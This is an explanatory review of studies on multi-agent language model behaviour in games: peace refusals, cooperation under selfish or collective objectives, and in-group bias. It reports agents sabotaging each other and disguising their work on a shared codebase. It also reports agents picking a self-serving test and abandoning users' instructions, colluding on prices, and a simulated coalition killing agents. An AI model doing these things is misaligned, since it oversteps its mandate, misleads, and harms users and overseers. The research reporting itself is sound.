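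Agents may refuse peace even when the agreement would be enforced. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which two models fight a war, accepting a peace proposal ends the match at once as a draw. The agents accepted one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. A win earns 3 points and a draw earns 1, so if a defeat earns nothing, an agent should refuse peace whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above one in three. Two evenly matched sides can both correctly believe this. Under this scoring, the players' combined score is 2 after a draw and 3 after a victory, so even an agent told to maximise that total would prefer a victory by either side to a draw.

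### Three agents and one codebase

In all these games, the agents act for themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary work. Three copies of the same Claude model each received an instruction to rewrite the same piece of server software in a new programming language, but each had a different target language. None had a numerical score, and none knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours and enough control over the shared machine to undo one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted the results into four groups:

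- force, where one agent locks the others out;
- passivity, where all but one give up;
- truce, where all of them agree on a resolution;
- no settlement.

Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting and disguising its own work. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached some kind of settlement within two hours in most episodes.

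The 98 per cent figure describes how the episodes ended, but in some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left apology notes in the shared files, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. Anthropic suggests that the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider the others' goals. A LessWrong post about the research, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the possibility that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate.

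All three agents were copies of one model, which may also have mattered, since each could probably predict how the others would reason. But similar agents don't always cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### When a truce costs the users

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament instead of leaving the decision to a human. Each would produce its version, and the best-performing one would win. The agent working in Rust proposed a measurable test that it expected to win, and in its private reasoning called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be shopping for a favourable measure. The other two lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

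The software could move to only one of the three languages, so the agents were bound to disappoint at least two of the three users. Fighting until one agent won would have disappointed the same number and done more damage. The objection to the tournament is that the agents chose which users to disappoint, using a test that one agent had picked to suit itself. A user might have cared more about easy maintenance than speed, or might have preferred to keep the old version after learning of the conflict.

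How much an unfair tournament matters depends on how much damage fighting would have done. Suppose a successful rewrite is worth 9 to the user who asked for it, each agent has a one in three chance of winning a fight, and the fight costs each user 1 in damage. Fighting is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to each user, or 6 in total. A fair tournament is worth 3 to each. If Rust has an 80 per cent chance in the tournament and the others have 10 per cent each, the Rust user expects 7.2 and the other two expect 0.9 each. The total is still 9, so an agent that counted all three users equally would prefer either tournament to fighting, even though the rigged one leaves two users worse off than a fight would. The rigged tournament is better than a fight for everybody only when the damage to each user exceeds 2.1.

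Damage on that scale is plausible when agents are disabling one another's access to a live system. One Mythos Preview agent worried about an endless struggle that would leave the system unusable. Even a lopsided truce may be better than that. But the agents could also stop and ask the users, which avoids most of the damage and leaves the choice with them. Asking causes some delay and only works if a human is available to answer. Anthropic's "truce" category includes both outcomes, so the 98 per cent figure doesn't show how often the users got to decide.

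Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, whether the tournament counts as collusion depends on the baseline. The tournament also fits that definition awkwardly, because the losing agents gave up their tasks entirely and so gained nothing by the only objective they had been given. If the three users are colleagues in one company, their employer probably prefers one working system to three faithful agents, but if they are competitors, an agent that readily concedes represents its user poorly. O'Neill and colleagues' agents, which accepted most offers unchanged, won more often after a prompt told them to ask for better terms. Agents that readily agree can also hurt people who have no agent in the conversation, as when Anthropic's agents, each told to maximise its own profit, agreed on minimum prices.

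## Agents told to serve the whole group, and selfish players among them

If every agent wants the highest total for all players, nobody has a reason to attack or free-ride, so pacts should be unnecessary. Language-model agents told to pursue this goal become more generous. But they sometimes give when giving lowers the total, and selfish players in the same population often earn more than they do.

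### Own energy or everyone's energy

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a game that differ mainly in one line of the prompt. Each agent is told to maximise its own energy in one version and "the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined" in the other. The five agents run on small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Writing each token uses up some of an agent's energy, and larger models use more per token. Each day, an agent can attempt a quiz question worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, donate energy or do nothing. Agents who solve the same question split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates to it.

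The agents never donated in the five standard games when each had its own score, but when they shared a score, the agent running Gemma spent 29 per cent of its turns donating. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out. The donations kept those models active for longer, but the Gemma agent shut down in two of the five games, which never happened when it had its own score.

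These donations probably lowered the total. Under the shared score, the largest model earned 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so a donation of 100 units returned only about 36 to the group. An agent that was good at maximising the total would have left that model switched off. The donors may have expected the largest model to do better on hard questions. The prompt also describes staying active as the agents' primary motivation, so the donors may have been trying to keep the whole group active.

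When Hansen and colleagues charged all models the same rate per token, no agent ran out of energy or donated under either objective. The published averages suggest that the five agents together gained roughly 13,800 units when each pursued its own score and 12,700 when they pursued the shared score. With only five games per version, this difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shared score helped.

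Communication between agents prevented more wasted effort than the shared score did. Before choosing, each agent could recommend an action to every other agent. Without these recommendations, the number of times agents chose the same question rose from 13 to 21 per game when agents pursued their own scores, and from 9 to 21 when they pursued the shared score.

Another version let agents spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times, and only when it had its own score. Sabotage uses up a turn and earns nothing, so an agent maximising its own energy has little reason to try it, although an agent told to beat the others might. Agents with their own scores also more often recommended the same question to several others while planning to do something else themselves.

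Hansen and colleagues did not test a third objective, the total of only two or three of the five agents. Their results therefore can't show whether the donors would have let agents outside that group shut down, or sabotaged them.

### Sharing that costs nothing

Some agents fail to help even when they share an objective and lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. Each agent's tasks required information held by other agents. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

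The eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as a program that played perfectly, OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50 per cent, and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had a program handle either the requests or the answers. o3 reached 95 per cent when the program answered every request, but only 15 per cent when the program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them. In its private reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, although the game had no market and the agents would have gained nothing from one.

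The evidence that o3-mini was also unwilling to help is weaker. It reached only 17 per cent when the program made the requests, but it answered 95 per cent of requests in ordinary games. The large number of automatic requests may simply have confused it.

A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Yadav and colleagues conclude that some models need a private reward before they will help. But the bonus also adds to the system's revenue, so it gives even an agent trying to maximise that revenue more reason to send. Telling o3 the best policy (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised its output by 83 per cent without changing any payoffs. So part of the problem was that o3 didn't turn a general objective into the right actions.

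### Strategies written in advance

The largest experiment here gives each agent an attitude instead of a numerical objective. Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies and turn them into code. Each model wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in total. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256.

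In each round, a player either cooperates or defects. Cooperating means contributing in the public goods and collective-risk games, and taking a small harvest in the common-pool game. To compare the programs, Willis and colleagues ran each one against every possible sequence of choices by three opponents over seven rounds. The table shows how often the programs cooperated, first with the collective instruction and then the selfish one.

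| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

The instruction clearly matters, but these figures come from testing the programs in 5,461 possible situations, so they are not cooperation rates in real games. About three-quarters of those situations are final-round decisions, because there are far more possible histories by the last round than in earlier ones. Selfish programs almost always defect in the last round because they have no later cooperation to protect.

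In the public goods game, where contributions are doubled and shared among everyone, most collective programs contribute only if enough others do. On average, Gemini's programs were closest to a rule of contributing only if all three opponents did so in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing if at least one did. A typical GPT program contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half the group, including itself, contributed in the round before.

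### Too many contributors

In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, each player starts a round with one unit, which it can keep or contribute. If at least half the players contribute, the group averts a disaster and everyone receives 2. Otherwise, the contributions are wasted. For a group of four, the results are:

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Total |
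|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |

The total is highest when exactly two players contribute. A third contributor would give up a unit without benefiting anyone. Having exactly two contributors is also a Nash equilibrium, since a contributor who dropped out would see their payoff fall from 2 to 1. The players' only conflict is over who has to contribute.

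Yet the collective programs cooperated more in this game than in either of the others. Groups earned the most when only about half their members were collective. With more collective members than that, too many players contributed and the group's total earnings fell.

Some surplus is sensible as insurance. If four players choose independently, the expected total is highest when each contributes with a probability of about 77 per cent. In a group of 64, where the proportion of contributors is more predictable, the best probability is about 63 per cent. After the first round, the players know how many contributed. Once exactly half have contributed, everyone could swap roles each round and average 2.5, instead of the 2 each player gets when all contribute. But this works only if the others follow the same rule, and the players' prompt includes a warning that they share no norms.

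Insurance can explain some of the extra contributions, but GPT's collective programs cooperated in 91 per cent of the situations tested. They seem to be based more on how a cooperative player is expected to behave than on what would produce the highest total. This may still comply with the instruction, which called for an "altruistic" or "prosocial" strategy and didn't mention a total. Hansen and colleagues explicitly gave their agents the total as an objective, but the agents still made donations that probably reduced it.

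### The common pool

In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, such as a forest. A group of four starts with a stock of 16, the most the pool can hold. With a full pool, a restrained player takes 2 and a greedy one takes 4. If all four show restraint, 8 units remain and the stock grows back to 16, so each player can take 2 in every round. If all four are greedy, they empty the pool in the first round and get nothing afterwards. In general, if $S'$ units remain after the harvest and the capacity is $K$, the next stock is

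$$S_{t+1} = \min\!\left(S' + 2S'\left(1 - \frac{S'}{K}\right),\; K\right)$$

One greedy player earns less in a small group because it depletes the shared pool faster. In a group of four where the other three always show restraint, the pool shrinks steadily, and the greedy player earns about 46 over 20 rounds, not much more than the 40 it would get through restraint. The others drop from 40 to about 23 each. In a group of 64, one greedy player barely affects the pool and earns about 79.

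Group size had a similar effect on the programs. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the mix of collective and selfish players, but in groups of 64 they reached only half the possible welfare, even when all were collective. Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well among themselves at every group size. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents that each had to keep themselves running also overused a shared energy reserve. They could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, and the study describes their overuse as self-defeating.

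Surprisingly, when given the word "collective" in the common-pool game, all three models wrote programs that were more like the selfish ones than like those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

One possible reason is that the highest total requires everyone to show restraint until the last round and then take everything left. A program that did this would look selfish in a test dominated by final-round decisions. This can't be the full explanation, because "collective" also produced the programs closest to the selfish ones in the public goods game, where defecting in the last round lowers the total. So "collective", the word that sounds most like a shared score, produced less cooperation than "altruistic" did.

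### Selfish players in the group

A group can do well despite a few selfish players. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude's and GPT's programs collapsed only when the share of collective programs fell to around 40 per cent. Two of the published GPT programs show how cooperation can survive. The collective program contributes at the start and continues if at least half the group contributed. The selfish program contributes only after two rounds in which at least half of its opponents did.

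In a group with 40 copies of the collective program and 24 copies of the selfish one, 40 of the 64 players contribute in each of the first two rounds. That is enough for the collective players to keep contributing and for the selfish ones to start in the third round. Everyone then contributes until the last round, when the selfish players stop. With 30 collective and 34 selfish players, only 30 contribute in the first round. That is less than half, so the collective players stop, and nobody contributes again.

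Groups of only GPT's selfish programs got almost the lowest possible total, because each program waited for others to contribute first. Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely to contribute in the first round, so even all-selfish groups did well. Gemini was therefore the most reliable model when selfish players were in the majority, although its collective programs were the least cooperative.

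The players can't send messages or see who defected, so they can't make pacts or punish a particular free-rider. A player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as it hurts the free-riders. The selfish players can't target anyone either, so these experiments test how well collective agents withstand free-riding, not attacks or coalitions. In Welfare Diplomacy, the other countries can at least try to punish a raider by taking its territory.

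### When users copy whoever earns more

People may also switch to agents that do better for them. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in random groups, and the user then compared results with one other user. The better that other user had done, the more likely the first was to copy their model and attitude. The table shows the average state after 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from 0 per cent (the lowest total the rules allow) to 100 per cent (the highest).

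| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish agents took over in every game. The 23 per cent for collective risk is no better a result than the 4 per cent for public goods, because it is roughly what a group gets if nobody contributes. The lowest possible total is below that and occurs when 31 players contribute, one fewer than the group needs.

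Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect collective players because some groups will, by chance, contain only collective players. Suppose that, in a simplified version of the public goods game, collective players contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone did, while selfish players never contribute. In an all-collective group of four, each player earns 40 over 20 rounds. A selfish player with three collective partners earns 21.5, because its partners stop contributing after one round. In any group with a selfish player, a collective player earns only half a unit less than if it had never contributed.

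Under these assumptions, collective players earn more on average once they make up about 30 per cent of the population. In groups of 64, they need about 95 per cent, because one selfish member is enough to end cooperation. A more forgiving rule would keep cooperation going, but a selfish player could then gain almost a full unit every round by free-riding.

In the collective-risk game, small groups offered less protection against selfish players. Collective programs often contribute even when the group already has enough contributors, so a selfish player can earn 3 without causing a disaster, while each collective program earns 2.

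Welfare could rise even as the share of collective users fell. When Willis and colleagues made users more responsive to differences in earnings in the common-pool game with groups of four, the share of collective users fell from 56 to 12 per cent, but welfare rose from 91 to 94 per cent. Gemini's selfish programs had become dominant, and in small groups they kept the pool healthy.

Huynh and colleagues studied imitation in their own six-agent collective-risk game, varying the population size while keeping the group size fixed. In a population of six, all the agents play in the same group, where whoever pays least always earns most. Selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often skipped its last payment. At 90 per cent risk, groups selected this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed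 groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid an equal share. Members of successful groups could then earn more than free-riders whose groups had failed.

### Models without a collective instruction

Agents can contribute too much even without being told to serve the group. Under Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt, which states no objective, four of the five models contributed about 20 of their 40 units, an equal share of the target, at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which helped nobody. Grok 4.20 contributed about 37 units in that case, and it generally kept contributing after the group had reached its target.

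Huynh and colleagues then told the players that only their own final cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, this cut Claude Haiku 4.5's payments from 18 units under a neutral prompt to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, but Grok still paid about 37. At 10 per cent risk, Claude and Gemini went back to paying about 20, although a player who pays nothing keeps 36 on average even if the group fails. They did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so the drop at zero risk could come from having any clear objective, not specifically a selfish one.

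The effect of an instruction also depends on how cooperative a model is without it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The sample prompt for the prisoner's dilemma gives the payoffs and the history but no objective. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that test coordination or strategic reasoning.

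Affonso finds that the company behind a model predicts cooperation better than the model's size or generation does. The four larger Claude models all had cooperation rates between 69 and 72 per cent. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 54 per cent and Google's from 8 to 57, so knowing the company helps little in predicting how any one of those models will behave. Cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. Upgrading an agent's model without changing its prompt may therefore make the agent much more selfish or generous.

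Models with similar cooperation rates can also follow different strategies. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. A partner that expected Gemini to keep cooperating would lose out in the last round.

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) filled in a suggested choice in two group games and varied only the sentence that presented it. The same model could follow the suggestion under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Hansen and colleagues used a single phrasing for each objective, so their comparison may partly measure the effect of phrasing.

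Agents with their own scores can reach the best outcome for all players if the prompt includes instructions for doing so. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents bid for shares of a network's capacity over ten rounds, each maximising its own total. The prompt included an explanation that everyone would gain by bidding less, and advice to match low bids and punish high ones. The agents came close to the highest combined payoff for the bidders, but in larger groups they did so only if they could see one another's bids rather than just the sum.

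Yao and colleagues call this outcome the social optimum, but they count only the bidders' gains. Suppose two bidders each value the full capacity at 2. If they compete, each bids 0.5 and gets half the capacity, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, and the net gain rises to 0.9. The network operator, who collects the bids, then receives 0.2 instead of 1, so the bidders' extra 0.8 comes from the operator.

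## Agents told to care for their own group, and how they treat outsiders

Language-model agents that care for only one group have ignored the other players, worked with them and attacked them. In one simulation, an agent proposed at the first step that the others join it in killing two players who had not yet done anything.

### Four moral types and one food supply

The hunter-gatherer simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* starts with eight agents, all running on GPT-5-mini. Two belong to each moral type:

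- selfish agents care about nobody else, including their own children;
- kin-focused agents care only about relatives, and may rob, attack or kill anyone else if it helps the family;
- reciprocal agents care about other reciprocal agents and about universal ones;
- universal agents care about everyone, and must not rob or fight even when someone attacks them.

Whatever their type, all agents have the same measure of success, which is how large their family is at the end.

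Agents start with 20 health points and die if they run out or grow too old. They can gather plants safely or hunt animals, which fight back. A kill usually takes about four hunters, and whoever strikes the last blow gets all the food and decides whether to share it. Agents can also send messages, give away health points, rob or fight each other, and have children, who inherit their type.

The agents are equally strong, so an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time. An agent loses 1 point when it attempts a robbery and takes 3 from the victim if it succeeds, for an average gain of 0.8. An agent that starts a fight also loses 1 point. If the attack succeeds, the victim loses 6 points, but the attacker gets none of them. Fighting therefore makes sense only if the attacker benefits later from the victim's weakness or death. Killing an agent with 20 points takes four successful hits, or about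 seven attempts, so a lone attacker needs about seven rounds, while four attackers need about two.

### Which types survived

The researchers ran the simulation 20 times, for up to 80 steps each. In the baseline setting, food was plentiful, agents had two rounds for messages and gifts before each round of hunting and gathering, and everyone could see everyone else's type. Each of the other three settings changed one of these conditions. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had a living member at the end.

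| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Half the food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One social round | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the baseline setting, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and spent their surplus on their own children. Like the free-rider in the public goods game, they were outsiders who benefited from others' generosity. They did worse when they had less support. In one run with a single social round, a kin-focused parent spent 10 points on having a child, gave it 2 more and then starved. The child died soon afterwards.

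Caring agents formed coalitions mainly to hunt. In a separate test of whom agents would invite, universal agents invited everybody, while the other types preferred reciprocal and universal partners. Some selfish agents chose weak partners because they planned to monopolise the food later. Coalition members also needed time to talk. In one run with a single social round, a universal agent proposed a four-way hunt, but the hunters couldn't confirm the plan. All four attacked the same animal separately and none got the reward.

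*Why Are We Moral?* concludes that cooperation drives survival and that selfishness does badly in every setting. The overall totals fit this conclusion, with universal agents surviving in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. But in the baseline setting, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones, and the most successful type cared only about its family.

Four runs per setting are too few for finer comparisons. Surviving in three runs out of four is consistent with a true survival rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types, but this would happen one time in sixteen even if their chance of surviving had stayed at the baseline's one half. The best-supported result is that loyalty to a small group seems to work well in good conditions and badly in harsh ones. Kin-focused agents were the leading type in seven of eight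 baseline runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5, but with GPT-5-mini they survived in none of the eight runs with less food or less time to talk.

### The killing of two selfish agents

In one run with scarce food, agents 7 and 8 were selfish. At step 1, agent 4, which was reciprocal, called them "threats to us" and proposed that the others build up their health and then eliminate them. Agent 7 attacked agent 8 at step 2 and kept attacking until step 9. It reasoned that an agent of its own type would compete with it most directly and was therefore "most dangerous". Agent 8 never hit back and spent its turns asking the coalition to hunt with it, but the coalition ignored it.

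At step 10, agent 5, which was kin-focused, killed agent 8. At step 15, agents 4 and 5 together killed agent 7, which by then had no possible ally left. Both selfish agents died childless. (The timing is odd, because the paper also says that the original agents die of old age after about ten steps.)

The plan can't have started as punishment, because agent 4 proposed it before anyone had attacked. Agent 7 later did something to agent 8 that deserved punishment, but the coalition killed agent 8, the victim, first.

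Self-defence is more plausible. The researchers had told all the agents that a player's type reliably predicts its behaviour, and selfish agents are willing to steal and fight. With little food available, waiting would have given the selfish agents time to rob others and have selfish children. But the coalition could have taken the milder step of refusing to hunt or share food with them, and it was already refusing agent 8's offers. The published account doesn't suggest that agent 8 had harmed anyone.

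The victims lost, so the killings count as collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition if at least two members of the coalition gained from the plan. The attackers probably gained, because fewer agents were competing for food, but the researchers didn't replay the run without the plan to check. The killing of agent 8 looks more like collusion than defence. The killing of agent 7 is harder to classify, because agent 7 had shown that it would attack without provocation.

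The coalition also included agents that didn't count each other's welfare. Agent 4 was told to care only about reciprocal and universal agents, and agent 5 only about relatives. Their objectives were separate, but they had the same enemy. Universal agents couldn't have joined in the killing without breaking their own rules.

### What the prompts dictate

In the main text, the researchers attribute individual behaviour to the agents' instructions and call population-level results, such as which type survives, "emergent". The agents mostly followed their instructions, and GPT-5 inferred their types from their actions with about 89 per cent accuracy.

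The killings were partly prompted and partly emergent. According to *Why Are We Moral?*, no prompt scripted agent 4's proposal. But the form in which agents record their memories has fields for planning joint retaliation against hunters who refuse to share a kill, and one of the suggested goals is to fight the offender "to death". Agent 4 went further by planning a joint attack on agents that hadn't yet wronged anyone, but the form already contained the idea of killing someone as a group.

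Similarly, the selfish agents' instructions allow them to fight for resources but don't name a target. Agent 7 worked out for itself that the other selfish agent was its worst enemy. In an appendix, the researchers call this view of other selfish agents "entirely emergent" too, even though it belongs to individual agents, not the population. They call the resulting pattern "self-purging", but also describe killings between agents as rare, so killings can't explain most of the runs in which selfish agents died out.

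### Do rival teams cooperate more?

Some researchers think people became cooperative because they met the same partners repeatedly while their groups competed with others. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea on three open models of around 14 billion parameters each. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, split into two teams of three in the conditions that involved teams. In each round, the two players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its opponent got 0. Either player could end a match early.

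The conditions differed in both the opponents and the objective. The last three columns show how often agents cooperated, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Condition | Opponents | Goal in the prompt | Qwen3 | Phi4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | Everyone | "highest personal score" | 22% (20–23) | 21% (18–24) | 50% (48–53) |
| Team competition | Other team only | "highest group score" | 23% (20–25) | 13% (11–16) | 59% (56–62) |
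| Both combined | Everyone | "highest group and personal score" | 32% (29–34) | 43% (40–46) | 55% (52–57) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the condition that combined repeated play with team competition, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between groups encouraged cooperation within them. But the repeated-play condition had no team score, and the team-competition condition had no matches between teammates, so the team score could explain the increase even if rivalry had no effect.

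An agent that only tries to maximise its team's total points should cooperate in the 6 matches between teammates and defect in the 9 matches between teams. Cooperating with a teammate instead of defecting raises the team's total for that round from 5 to 6 or from 2 to 5, depending on what the teammate does. Cooperating with a rival lowers it by 1 or 2 points. If all matches lasted equally long, this agent would cooperate 40 per cent of the time, close to Phi4's 43 per cent. To test whether rivalry affects cooperation, an experiment would have to keep the team score and remove the other team.

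The increase in cooperation on first moves is more surprising, because agents didn't yet know who their opponent was or which team it belonged to, but the team score may explain it too. In the combined condition, Qwen3 cooperated on 39 per cent of first moves and Phi4 on 43 per cent, compared with 27 and 29 per cent in repeated play. Two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates. With these payoffs, an agent trying to maximise its team's points in that round should therefore cooperate with an unknown opponent whenever opponents cooperate less than 43 per cent of the time.

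Tonini and Galke don't report the teams' scores, because agents played different numbers of rounds, so the other team's losses are unknown. The team-competition condition, where all the opponents were outsiders, offers some evidence of how agents treat them. Given a team score, only Phi4 cooperated less with outsiders than it did with all opponents when given its own score (13 per cent compared with 21). Qwen3 cooperated about as often, and Cogito cooperated more. Cogito did worst on questions about the rules and its opponents' behaviour, so it may have cooperated more because it understood the game poorly. Mutual defection leaves both teams worse off than mutual cooperation, because each player gets 1 point instead of 3.

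### Dividing points between two groups

Agents can favour a group even if its name means nothing and nobody has told them to care about it. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted psychologist Henri Tajfel's classic experiment, in which people divided rewards between members of arbitrary groups. They randomly divided 64 agents into two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 columns, which set the points for two recipients. Column 7 treated the recipients equally, and lower-numbered columns favoured the first. Three versions of the task varied how much the second recipient lost for each point the first gained. The table gives the average column chosen.

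| Loss per point gained | Both recipients from own group | One from each group | One from each group, the other group human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

In the one-for-one version, column 7 gives each recipient 12 points. The agents' average choice was 4.17, which gives about 14.8 points to the member of their own group and 9.2 to the outsider. Agents also favoured their own group when this reduced the total points. In the version with a two-point loss, the even split gives both recipients zero. The average choice lay between column 4, which gives the group member 6 points and the outsider −9, and column 5, which gives them 4 and −5.

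Favouritism was strongest when outsiders lost least from it. In that version, favouring either recipient raises the combined total, but maximising the total does not by itself explain the agents' choices. When both recipients belonged to their own group, the agents stayed near the middle, although an extreme column would have given a higher total. They seem to have cared about equality within the group and much less about equality between groups.

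When Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism disappeared, and choices no longer differed significantly from those between two members of the same group. The researchers suggest that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly. This condition also put all 64 agents in one group instead of splitting them 32 to 32, so the description of the other group wasn't the only change, though it's hard to see why a larger group would remove the bias.

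### Stakes, observed norms and reputation

The agents in that experiment could not have kept the points they gave away. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether favouritism survives when agents must give up points they could have kept. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between one member of each group. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points. In one version it had to give all ten away, and in the other it could keep some. Chen ran about 4,400 of these eight-agent simulations with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

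Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the number it gives to the outsider. In the table, the effect of history is how much the ten earlier rounds add to favouritism when the labels are visible. The last two columns come from tests in which Chen wrote the history and hid the labels.

| Model | Label alone, must give all points | Label alone, may keep points | Effect of history, may keep points | Own group favoured itself | Own group favoured the other |
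|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the option to keep points cut the effect of the label by 4.39 points (95 per cent interval 3.40 to 5.38). The option reduced the label's effect in all twelve OpenAI models where that effect was large. The effect of history, by contrast, was about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also extended to strangers who had the group's label but hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds.

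The scripted histories suggest that agents copy what they have seen their group do. When the history showed everyone splitting points equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in every OpenAI model. When it showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, every OpenAI model also favoured the other group. GPT-6 Astra seemed impartial in ordinary games because every copy started with an even split and then saw only even splits, but it took sides once the history showed others doing so. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

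An individual's reputation could outweigh group membership. When the member of the agent's own group had been stingy and the outsider generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still gave more to the member of their own group. Chen also found that changing the wording could shift the results by about 2 points, and that one plain-prose version removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini. The conclusion about history is therefore better supported for the stronger models.

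The labels in Chen's experiments carried no information, so an agent had little reason to act on them when points were at stake. The hunter-gatherer coalition condemned two agents for their type before they had any record, but the label "selfish" did carry information, because according to the rules of the simulation, a player's type predicts its conduct.

### Favouring one's own and attacking a rival

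When an agent has to divide a fixed number of points, favouring its own group leaves less for the other group. An agent that is indifferent to outsiders would therefore make the same choice as one that wants them to lose. Researchers can tell the two apart only by giving the agent an option that hurts an outsider without directly benefiting anyone, such as the fight in the hunter-gatherer simulation.

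In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) had 20 agents interact over 500 turns. They could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip about one another, offer an alliance, or stay neutral. These actions raised or lowered trust on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agents could see two arbitrary group labels, by the end they trusted their own group more than the other group, by between 0.014 and 0.100 across the six models tested. When the labels were hidden, the difference was close to zero. Visible labels did not increase the number of hostile actions, but mainly changed who received the friendly ones.

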